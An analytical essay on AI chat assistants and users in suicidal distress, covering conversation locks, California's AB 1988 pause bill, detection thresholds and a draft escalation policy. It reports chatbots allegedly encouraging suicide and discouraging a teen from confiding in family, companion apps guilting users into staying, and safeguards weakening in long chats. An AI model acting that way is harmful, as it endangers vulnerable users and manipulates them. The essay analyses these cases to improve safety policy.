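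If the chat continues, safeguards can weaken, and by the third hour the assistant may be more likely to agree to something it refused in the first. The developer should therefore give the model a fresh context in the background, without interrupting the replies, and include a note of what the person has disclosed and whether they have the means to harm themselves. The assistant should also ask whether the person is safe tonight, offer a crisis line that is open now, and help them decide whom to ring when people wake up.

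## Ending or pausing a conversation with someone in distress

A time cap ends a chat regardless of what the person has just written. A developer can also end a conversation because of what the person wrote, and existing approaches to this almost contradict each other. Anthropic lets Claude end some abusive chats, but not when the user might be in danger. A California bill would have stopped companion chatbots from responding when a user kept talking about wanting to harm themselves.

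### What the person loses

Most conversations have a *natural close*. For example, the person says goodnight, and the assistant perhaps asks about tomorrow and lets them go. The other ways of stopping all take something away from the person, some much more than others.

| Kind of ending | What stops | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Natural close | Nothing, because the person leaves | Come back at any time |
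| Refused topic | Help with one request or subject | Talk about everything else |
| Pause | All replies, until a set time or a human decision | Wait, or go elsewhere |
| Locked thread | One conversation | Open a new one immediately |
| Suspended account | The whole service | Appeal, or open another account |

Refusing to discuss a topic should harm the person less than pausing or ending the conversation. If someone asks how many tablets would kill them, the assistant can decline to answer and ask what has happened tonight. But if it only says it can't discuss this, the person may feel that the conversation is over, even though they can still send messages.

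Suspending an account is the most drastic step, and it doesn't reliably keep the user out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but hadn't alerted the Canadian police, who could have checked on her. After the shooting, it discovered that she had opened another account.

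### When Claude can end a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to lock a conversation in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and no hope of a productive exchange remains. Claude may also do it when the user explicitly asks it to end the chat.

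The user then sees a notice that Claude has ended the chat, with buttons for starting a new one and giving feedback. They can't add messages to that chat, but their other conversations stay open. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't have to lose a long conversation. This also lets a determined user go back to just before the abuse and start again.

Claude's ability to end conversations seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to trigger it, in which Claude kept chatting. One attempt proves little, but the result fits Anthropic's description of the cases where Claude would end a conversation as extreme.

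Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly for Claude's sake rather than the user's. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. In simulations, it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and presents the feature as an easy precaution in case it does.

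The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die*, object that the precaution could harm what it is meant to protect. They argue that if anything here has interests, it is probably each *instance*, the run of the model within a single conversation, rather than the model as a whole. Instances don't share information and can behave very differently from each other. An instance that ends its conversation for good may therefore be ending its own existence, and nobody has explained this to it. The objection is weaker if Anthropic keeps the chat and someone later continues it, which Goldstein and Lederman compare to waking from a dreamless sleep. It also applies whenever a user closes a chat and never returns, so it isn't specific to this feature.

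For people in distress, the most important part of the policy is that Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception is fairly broad because Claude doesn't have to be sure of the risk. However, it doesn't cover someone who is miserable and abusive but in no immediate danger, who could still be locked out of the thread.

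Anthropic has since extended the feature from its main app to Claude Code, a programming tool. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, mentions that Claude can end conversations with abusive users in both. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended some conversations in 2023, but the journalist James O'Donnell found in October 2025 that only Anthropic had built a tool for its models to end conversations completely.

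### The case for hanging up

In *Why AI should be able to “hang up” on you* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), O'Donnell argues that companies should be prepared to have their chatbots end conversations for the user's sake. He cites reports of long conversations that fed people's delusions or deepened a crisis. Companies mostly respond by redirecting the user to help, but a user can easily get around that. Ending the conversation would stop the harmful replies, though O'Donnell accepts that it won't solve everything.

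**Some conversations seem to leave people worse off.** The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than a dozen cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to a suicide, self-harm or violence. In one, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT spent four hours encouraging a suicidal 23-year-old in Texas and praised his suicide note. If that is accurate, almost any interruption would have been better than continuing. A list of the worst cases can't show how common they are, but the argument for ending or pausing some conversations only requires that such cases exist.

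Before a harmful conversation can be ended, someone or something has to recognise that it is harmful. The model writing the harmful replies is poorly suited to this, because it has already failed to recognise the problem. A separate program could monitor the chat. If it detected harm, it could pass the next reply to a more careful model, or clear the earlier messages and leave a note about the danger, instead of ending the conversation. OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to a different model in 2025.

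Ending the conversation is therefore the better choice only if every further reply would add to the harm. This could be true of someone who believes that the chatbot is a conscious being who has chosen them for a mission, and who takes even a careful reply as a sign that the being is still there. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to O'Donnell that reasons to stop might include delusional themes or a model encouraging the user to avoid people.

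**Ending a conversation has to reduce the harm, not just move it elsewhere.** A user whose thread is locked can open a new one within seconds, but the lock may still help because the new chat starts without the hundreds of messages that may have weakened the model's safeguards. However, someone upset by the lock may switch to another company's chatbot with worse safeguards, or stop talking to anyone. Pistilli warned that simply stopping can be dangerous when a person has formed an extreme bond. OpenAI told O'Donnell that experts had told it continuing the dialogue might be better than cutting it off.

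The argument is strongest when the assistant itself has become the danger. It gives much less support to ending a conversation because the user is in danger. The two cases are easy to confuse because the user may say the same things in both.

### When stopping becomes abandonment

Psychologists' and doctors' rules about ending treatment support part of O'Donnell's argument. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. So a client's wish to continue isn't decisive. They may also end therapy if a client threatens them.

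The rules are stricter about how to stop. Before ending therapy, psychologists should discuss the ending with the client and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the client's actions make this impossible. The American Medical Association requires doctors to give patients enough notice to find another doctor, and to help transfer care when appropriate. The professions call it abandonment when a practitioner withdraws without taking these steps.

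The professional rules for therapists exist because people come to rely on help and may have nothing else in place. This can also happen with an AI assistant, since many people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had nobody they trusted to talk to. However, an assistant isn't a therapist, and someone who signed up for help with spreadsheets isn't its patient. Applying the rules in full would also be impractical, because a developer could hardly arrange a replacement listener for everyone whose chat it closes.

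Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health, and some had felt rejected by the safety filters when they were vulnerable. The study was small and didn't measure whether anyone was worse off the next day. A refusal may hurt and still be right, for example when the person has asked for help with a plan to die.

The order of the steps is the part of professional practice that applies most easily to AI assistants. A psychologist finds the next helper before leaving. After a thread is locked, the person has to find one alone, possibly while still upset about the lock.

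### The Raine family's allegation

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, are suing OpenAI. In an amended complaint from October 2025, they allege that ChatGPT's earlier guidelines required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. They also allege that in May 2024, days before launching the GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced this requirement with an instruction to stay in the conversation and keep talking, in order to increase engagement.

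The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, confirms part of the family's account. In 2024 it told the assistant not to quit conversations about mental health. The same passage told it to offer empathy and, if necessary, crisis resources. The family's claims about OpenAI's motive, and that the change helped cause their son's death, are allegations. OpenAI denies responsibility and argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

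That number isn't conclusive, because an assistant can recommend help and undermine the recommendation in the same conversation. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged the boy from confiding in his mother and gave him information about methods.

Taken alone, the instruction not to quit the conversation is quite close to what a psychologist would recommend. If the allegations are true, the worst failure was that ChatGPT kept talking to him while helping with the plan. It could have refused every request about methods and still continued the conversation. So the case is a stronger argument for firm refusals within a continuing conversation than for ending it. However, safeguards can weaken in very long chats, and a developer that can't prevent this has much less reason to tell its model never to end a conversation.

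### California's bill to require a pause

In February 2026, California Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act. *Companion Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, includes the bill's text with Pellerin's April amendments.

| | February version | April version |
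|---|---|---|
| First crisis statement | Sympathy, 988's contact details, and notice that a pause may follow | Sympathy, 988's contact details, and a warning that a second statement within 72 hours will suspend the chat |
| What triggers the pause | The user repeats or escalates the statement, or makes another | A second statement within 72 hours |
| What ends the pause | 20 minutes pass | A human moderator reviews the case and decides what to do |
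| Longest possible wait | 20 minutes | No limit |

Both versions applied to a *credible crisis expression*, a statement that in context reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others; a keyword alone wasn't enough. During the pause, the chatbot would have displayed links to 988 and a message saying that many people feel relief after a short talk with a counsellor. The operator couldn't call the pause a punishment or label the user's level of risk.

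The moderator would then have followed the company's own published policy. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this could mean lifting the pause, suspending the account, or notifying contacts or the authorities, and the bill gave none of these priority. The committee also considered general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini to be possible companion chatbots, so the bill could have covered much more than apps sold as AI companions.

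#### Why supporters wanted it

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Californian non-profit that runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill. It argued that chatbots aren't equipped to care for people in crisis, and that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. The Assembly Committee on Health's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the California Academy of Family Physicians also supported the bill, partly because it thought the necessary technology was already widely available.

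The bill's findings justified the pause on the grounds that moments of suicidal thinking often involve rumination and a narrowed focus rather than a fixed intention, and that interrupting the rumination can make the feeling less intense. The first claim is well supported. When Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people who had recently attempted suicide, nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of that attempt and the attempt itself.

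That finding is a reason to delay a person's access to pills or a gun by locking them up. A pause in a chat delays access to the listener instead, while the pills stay where they are, and for many of the people in that study 20 minutes would have been long enough to make the attempt. Crisis counsellors interrupt rumination by talking to the caller. The bill's findings referred to crisis counselling research but did not name a study of silence.

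The pause could still help if it led more people to contact 988. Someone who can keep chatting has little reason to call a stranger, and the pause removes that alternative. This hypothesis is reasonable, and a company could test it by comparing how many people open the 988 link with and without a pause. But some people who don't open the link during a pause would have no one to talk to, so the test would also have to follow them.

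#### What opponents and supporters worried about

The California Broadband & Video Association objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, which it thought would include many low-risk tools. It preferred New York's definition, which covers only software that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a personal dialogue. That definition would have narrowed the law, but it might also have excluded an assistant that someone confides in without being asked about their emotions.

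CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also objected that fixed steps and prescribed wording would stop companies from adapting as clinical practice changes, and that vague standards would expose them to lawsuits. It warned that human review could threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive matters, and that the definition of a crisis expression could include speech that wasn't about a crisis.

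An industry group has an interest in lighter rules, but Pellerin shared the last concern. The Assembly Committee on Health noted her feedback that the definition could be too broad, and suggested refining it so that low-risk remarks wouldn't lead to pauses. The main problem is probably the word "desire" in the definition. Someone who has felt an urge to cut themselves for years might well have triggered a pause by mentioning on Monday and again on Wednesday that they had resisted it.

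The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill, but its staff sent Pellerin's office three questions: whether moderators would need training in suicidal crises, what evidence supported the 72 hours, and whether the review should have a deadline. The missing deadline seems the most serious gap, because a company with one moderator could have left someone who wrote at midnight with a frozen screen until the office opened.

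Large companies could have afforded to do better. Suppose 15 million Californians use ChatGPT in a week. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, about 22,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If half of them triggered a pause and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 1,875 hours, or about 47 full-time staff. The wider definition would raise that number, perhaps several times over, but it would still be far below the thousands of counsellors needed for live conversations.

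#### What happened to it

AB 1988 passed three Assembly committees by votes of 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0 and reached the Senate on 21 May (California Assembly, *AB 1988*, 2026). A Senate committee then set three hearings but cancelled them all at Pellerin's request, with the cancellations recorded on 12, 22 and 26 June (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). In July, a memo to the state licensing board confirmed that the bill had died in the Senate's privacy committee (Helms, *Legislative Update*, 2026). CCIA published its objections on 22 June, the date recorded for the second cancellation, but the timing alone doesn't show that the industry stopped the bill.

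California instead passed Adam's Law, which includes time caps for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it.

### Apps that won't let people leave

Some companion apps instead pressure users to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this in the sample, so a companion app can be built without such tactics.

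The researchers also tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase looks so large partly because people normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and want to quit the app.

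These experiments didn't involve people in crisis, but the tactics would probably be worse for someone who is lonely and already finds it hard to stop. They also make the conversation less likely to end naturally, which is the only ending with no downside for the person. An assistant helps a tired user more by accepting "I should go to bed" the first time than by reminding them to take a break an hour later.

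An assistant shouldn't simply accept a goodbye from someone who has talked about dying. A message like "thanks for everything, bye" may itself be a warning, so the assistant should ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves tonight. Asking also delays their leaving, but it does so for their safety and without pretending that the software will be hurt.

A company can also end many relationships at once. When China's rules for human-like AI took effect in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the custom personas in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, but kept the general assistants. A user who had confided in one character every night lost it as completely as if their account had been suspended, though nothing they had written caused the closure. They could still talk to the general assistant, but it might not feel like the same listener.

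When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. The protests suggest that losing a familiar model matters to people, although those who protest are not typical users and some just preferred how the old model wrote. Still, a company that has to close a persona could borrow from the doctors' rule by announcing the date well in advance, letting users save their chats, and having the persona help them think about whom else they could talk to.

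### What this means for Case B

The person in Case B intends to die, has declined the crisis line and wants to keep talking. Under the April version of AB 1988, their first statement of that intent would have triggered the warning that, in effect, they would lose the conversation if they repeated it within three days. That gives a person who wants to keep talking a strong reason to stop mentioning suicide. If they do stop, the assistant loses its best source of information about the danger.

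The rule would also have made it risky to ask the right questions. The assistant needs to find out whether Case B has the means at hand and how soon they might act. An honest answer, such as "yes, they're next to me", could easily count as the second crisis statement and stop the chat just when the assistant should be asking them to put the pills out of reach. The February version would have had the same fault, though the silence would have ended after 20 minutes.

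A better rule would use the second statement to bring in a human moderator without stopping the assistant's replies. The moderator could review the chat and then join it or contact someone Case B has named. This keeps human review, the most sensible part of AB 1988, and the company could also train moderators in suicidal crises, which the bill didn't require. The assistant's replies must be safe in the meantime. If the monitoring software finds that they aren't, the company should switch to a safer model and tell Case B, because a sudden change of tone could otherwise seem like a rejection.

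The assistant should refuse anything that would help the person in Case B carry out the plan, however often they ask. It should let the conversation end once someone is with them, a counsellor has taken over, or the immediate danger has passed and they want to sleep. A promise to call a friend tomorrow isn't enough if the pills are still on the table.

### What this means for Case C

The user in Case C insults and threatens the assistant and sometimes hints at self-harm. Psychologists are allowed to end therapy with a client who threatens them, but that is to protect their own safety, and this user can't hurt a chatbot in the same way. Nobody knows whether Claude has interests that staying could harm, but a person who hints at self-harm certainly can die.

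The assistant should therefore first ask plainly about the hint: "You said you might hurt yourself. Are you thinking about doing that tonight?" It can add that it won't respond to the insults but does want an answer to this. If the person in Case C says yes, or gives an answer that leaves real doubt, the assistant should treat them like the person in Case B and put up with the abuse. If they credibly say no and continue the insults, it can warn them once and then lock the thread. The closing message should include a crisis line and say that they can open a new chat whenever they want.

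Abusive users may learn that mentioning self-harm keeps the chat open. But they gain very little by it if the assistant always responds with calm questions about their safety and doesn't react to the insults. Some will get bored and leave, and those who meant it will have been asked about their safety. The assistant should take repeated hints as seriously as the first. If the user in Case C opens a new chat after a lock and hints at self-harm again, the assistant should ask again, and a record of the earlier hints would help it notice whether they are becoming more specific.

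## Writing the policy as signals, thresholds and steps

In Case C, the assistant has to judge whether a denial of self-harm is credible. Software can't do that until someone at the company decides how sure is sure enough. A written policy makes this decision in advance, and it has to fix six things:

- the signals the assistant reads, and whether it reads them across separate chats
- the act that each signal triggers
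- what the wording must include and avoid
- what happens when the person refuses
- when a person can come back after a limit or a lock, and when the company stops treating them as at risk
- who answers for mistakes, both false alarms and misses.

Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm mostly covers the signals and the first step, which is to show a helpline banner. Either the user's own distress or a request for advice on helping someone else can trigger the banner. If a user or an outsider reports a concern that the software missed, staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't specify how certain the software must be before the banner appears, or what should happen if the user ignores it.

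### When acting is worth a false alarm

Let *p* be the chance that a user is in danger, and *L* the average loss if the user is in danger and nobody acts. Let *e* be the share of that loss that a particular action prevents, and *F* the loss the action causes when the user is not in danger.

If the company does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it still loses *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the act doesn't always work, and it adds (1 − *p*)*F* for the chance of a false alarm. Acting is therefore better when

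*p*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*F* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*F* < *peL*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eL*)

If the harm averted (*eL*) is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If the two are equally bad, it should act only when danger is more likely than not.

The table applies the formula to four acts, with *L* set at 1,000. All the values are invented.

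| Act | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Share of loss averted (*e*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a crisis line and keep talking | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Notify a contact the user chose | 20 | 10% | 17% |
| Notify a contact who is probably asleep | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| Pause the assistant's replies | 5 | 1% | 33% |

An offer only briefly irritates a user who didn't need it, so even a faint hint justifies one. A notification needs stronger evidence because the contact can't forget what it reveals. The threshold is higher still when the contact is asleep, because the notification is just as intrusive but less likely to help. A pause is less intrusive than a notification, but it has a higher threshold than notifying someone who is awake because stopping the replies does so little for a person in danger. If pauses leave people in danger worse off, *e* is negative and no value of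 *p* justifies one. California's AB 1988 would have suspended a chat after a second crisis statement, which could be justified only if *e* were positive.

The formula compares an act with doing nothing, so an assistant that has already offered a crisis line should count only what a notification would add. *F* also has to include the people who hear about an unwanted alert and stop confiding. The company doesn't bear these harms in the same proportions as its users. Because a family can sue over a missed warning and nobody sues over an irritating banner, a company that follows its own interests will probably show too many hotline numbers.

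### What an alarm is worth

The software that estimates *p* will wrongly flag many people, because danger is rare. Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in danger. The software flags 90% of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The second column of the table repeats the calculation with only 0.1% wrongly flagged.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
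|---|---|---|
| People in danger, flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other people, flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 57% |
| Review time, at ten minutes each | 1,889 hours | 391 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | 47 | 10 |

A detector that correctly clears 99% of the people who are safe still produces seven false alarms for every true one, so only about 12% of its alarms are true. Under the invented thresholds above, that is enough for an offer but not for a notification. A detector whose alarms are true 57% of the time meets both thresholds. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the first detector would need about 57,000 full-time reviewers and the second about 12,000.

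The better detector may also miss more people. If cutting false alarms to 0.1% meant catching only 60% of those in danger, 47% of alarms would be right, but the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 600.

The 0.15% is only illustrative, because OpenAI's estimate measures explicit signs of planning or intent rather than how many people are in danger. If only 0.05% were in danger, about 4% of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

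Unlike a detector, an assistant can ask. Suppose it responds to each of the 11,335 alarms in the first column by asking whether the person is thinking about killing themselves. If 70% of the people in danger say yes, and so do 5% of the others, then 945 people in danger and 499 others would say yes. The chance of danger after a yes is about 65%, and reviewing only those users would take 241 hours instead of 1,889. After a no, the chance is still about 4%, because 405 people in danger would also say no. So a no is a good reason not to notify anyone, but it isn't a reason to withdraw the offer of a crisis line.

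### How well anyone can tell

Researchers have had very little success predicting who will die by suicide. Franklin and colleagues (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed statistical models, many of them built on health records. For most of the models that predicted deaths, at most one in 100 of the people flagged died by suicide, largely for the reason given in the base-rate example.

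An assistant only needs to recognize whether the person typing is disclosing something dangerous now, which is easier than predicting who will die next year. Language models do this fairly well when the person is explicit. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes pilot studies in which models handled stated intentions much as a clinician doing triage would, but were inconsistent with passive or ambiguous statements. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

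Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The three models were about equally empathetic, but the later ones were better at detecting a crisis and gave less safe advice. A policy based only on measures of detection would have missed the decline in safety.

Several US states now require chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but lawyers and developers disagree about what this means. Hanson argues that the requirement is unclear because no method has proved accurate and scalable outside clinical settings, and researchers don't agree on which signals are most predictive. The laws also leave "suicidal ideation" undefined. Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise" instead, which may be no clearer.

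Hanson's other objection is about privacy. To detect risk, a company has to infer a user's mental state and keep some record of it, but Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health data. A Vermont law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their sensitive data. If the people most at risk do so, developers will be able to learn less about them.

A fair argument for the laws is that without them a company could match keywords or do nothing, and excuse itself indefinitely by saying that no validated method exists. But the term "evidence-based" doesn't demand much. Anthropic's protocol calls its approach evidence-based and cites in-house expertise, outside partners and best practice, without giving an error rate. Most of these laws require public reports, but these typically count referrals, which leaves out the people the software missed. A more useful law would require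 companies to publish their misses and false alarms on a common set of test conversations, and nobody would have to predict suicide to comply.

None of these laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, according to Hanson, so that decision stays with the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. So the new version starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms.

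OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, is more useful for the details on distress. It told the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk as it would to explicit ones if the context strongly suggested danger. In its example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line, not recommend a hardware store. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so these instructions probably still apply in some form.

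Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment and less on examples like the rope, but it sets a minimum that businesses building on Claude can't remove. ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* summarises this minimum as pointing users to emergency services or basic safety guidance when a life is at risk. The constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This suits someone who already has a therapist and doesn't want more referrals.

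OpenAI and Anthropic take fairly similar positions on reliance. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a section about keeping people connected to the wider world, which users and developers can't override. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes the signal as someone treating the model like a primary source of emotional support, and the response as encouraging contact with real people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company not to optimise for time on the service that doesn't benefit the user. Anthropic's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it.

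The 2026 Model Spec has a similar idea. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it also warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which OpenAI considers a risk of "paternalism or worse". The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. With Case A, it could mention the friends but couldn't limit the chats on the assumption that Case A will be grateful later.

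The documents differ most on whether the assistant may leave a conversation. The 2025 Model Spec said that in mental health discussions the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation", and it counted changing the subject after a suicidal statement as a violation. Users could override this default, for example by asking to talk about football instead. Claude may end an abusive chat unless someone might be at imminent risk. The two approaches lead to the same result in Cases A and B, but they could diverge in Case C, where the user is abusive and the hints may not amount to imminent risk.

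The 2025 version also had an example of a user frightened by someone lingering outside their home. The assistant was right to advise the user to call emergency services, but contacting the police itself was "overstepping". OpenAI can still alert people through its reviewers, so the example leaves the decision to alert someone to the company's staff instead of the model.

The new guidance on context in OpenAI's Model Spec affects any policy that relies on signals from multiple chats. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, reports that the model shouldn't use or mention context merely because it has it, and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. In the spec's example, a user told the model in the past that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts an email to her colleagues. By the same logic, an assistant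 that helps someone write to their sister shouldn't mention that person's suicidal thoughts unless the person wants it to.

Both documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### A sample policy

The following draft is for a general assistant used by adults. The levels roughly follow the order of the Columbia scale.

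| Level | Signal | What happens | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong distress, no sign of danger | The assistant keeps talking. If one subject fills five nights in two weeks, or the person has dropped contact with others, it says so and suggests one specific person to contact | It accepts this and waits a week before raising it again |
| 2 | A wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, an indirect hint, or self-harm | The assistant asks directly about suicide and offers a local crisis line | It keeps talking, and offers again when something changes |
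| 3 | Thoughts of suicide with a method, an intention or a plan | The assistant asks about timing and means, and offers a crisis line and a person the user trusts. A human reviewer starts reading | It asks what is in the way and helps with that |
| 4 | An attempt under way, or means at hand and an intention to act within hours, after the person has refused every offer | The reviewer decides whether to alert the user's chosen contact or, if that fails, emergency services. The assistant tells the person and keeps talking | The reviewer decides anyway |

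Six rules apply alongside the table:

1. No cap, pause or lock takes effect at level 2 or above.
2. The assistant never helps with a method, and never promises secrecy that the company can't keep.
3. At level 1, the assistant may lock an abusive chat after one warning. The closing message includes a crisis line, and the user can open a new chat immediately.
4. The level falls when the person denies the danger credibly or explains what has changed. A note of level 3 or 4 lasts 30 days, and the person can read and correct it.
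5. A second reviewer checks every alert sent without consent within 72 hours, as 988 centres aim to do, and also a random sample of chats in which nobody acted.
6. One named clinician answers for the policy. Users and contacts can complain to that person, and the company publishes its false alarms and misses every quarter.

No study supports five nights over four, or 30 days over 60. Setting specific numbers lets the company apply the same rule to everyone and see what happens when it changes one. The assistant's wording should stay flexible, except when it asks about suicide. The policy should require it to ask that question plainly, because wording like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" encourages the person to say no.

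The sample of chats in rule 5 matters because missed cases would otherwise go unnoticed. A contact will complain about a pointless alert, but someone the software overlooked usually won't. Courts may decide who is liable for mistakes. State attorneys general generally enforce the chatbot laws, and Hanson lists California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington among the states where individuals can also sue.

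### The three cases under this policy

Case A is at level 1 and talks about the breakup for a fifth night within a week. The assistant might say, "We've talked about the breakup every night this week, and you mentioned you'd stopped ringing your friends. Is there one you could text before we go on?" If Case A says no, the conversation continues and the assistant doesn't bring up contacting friends again for a week. The rule depends on memory. If Case A has switched memory off, the assistant only knows about the friends if Case A mentions them that night.

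Case B starts at level 3 because the user has stated an intention to die. A reviewer begins reading the conversation while the assistant asks about means and timing. The case moves to level 4 only if the pills are within reach, the user intends to take them tonight and every offer has failed.

The reviewer's options then depend on whether the person in Case B has named a contact. If not, the only option is to call emergency services. If an unwanted visit does 100 units of harm on the scale used earlier, and a visit averts 20% of the loss, the threshold for calling is a 33% chance that the person will act. Sharing an intention, a means and a time probably puts the person above that threshold, but nobody has measured how often people who write these things to an assistant go on to act.

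In Case C, the first hint of self-harm triggers level 2, so the assistant has to ask about suicide before it can lock the conversation. Suppose the user says no and goes back to the insults. If the hint was about as strong a piece of evidence as an alarm in the base-rate example, the remaining chance of danger is around 4%. That is too low to notify anyone but high enough to keep offering a crisis line. Rule 3 suits this level of risk because it allows the lock and puts the crisis line in the closing message.

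### Where reasonable people would set it differently

Someone who values privacy more could keep the same structure but rate the harm of an unwanted notification at 100 instead of 20, which raises the threshold for notifying from 17% to 50%. They might also object that at level 3 a stranger starts reading the chat before the person has agreed to anything. But a reviewer who first sees the chat at level 4 may need ten minutes to understand it, and the person may not have that long. The company could compromise by having software prepare a summary at level 3 and showing it to a human only at level 4.

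Others would remove emergency services from level 4, because fear of a police visit may keep more people from speaking openly than the visits save. Whether they are right depends partly on the country and on whether an ambulance or the police respond.

People also disagree about Case A. Some think an adult who wants to talk about a breakup for two hours a night doesn't need software to comment on it, and would find the comment slightly insulting. Others think a friend would have spoken up long before the fifth night. The draft follows the second view but allows the remark only once a week. In Case C, anyone who thinks it fairly likely that AI systems have interests would let the assistant lock the chat sooner, perhaps after the first credible no.

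A company could settle some of this with better data. It could measure how often a notified contact reaches the person in time, which mostly determines *e*, and ask people who had a false alarm how bad it was. But data can't settle how many unwanted alerts are worth one life saved.

### Minors, and places without a crisis line

For minors, the policy should bring in a human earlier, at level 2 if the signs persist. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* asks the model not to condescend to teenagers or treat them as adults, and to take extra care with self-harm and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. So if a 15-year-old writes "promise you won't tell my mum", the assistant should immediately explain what the company would tell a parent and when.

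The assistant should ask whether home is safe before the company alerts a parent. A reviewer should be able to alert another adult instead, such as a relative or school counsellor. The formula supports this, because an alert to a violent parent has a high *F* and may have a negative *e*.

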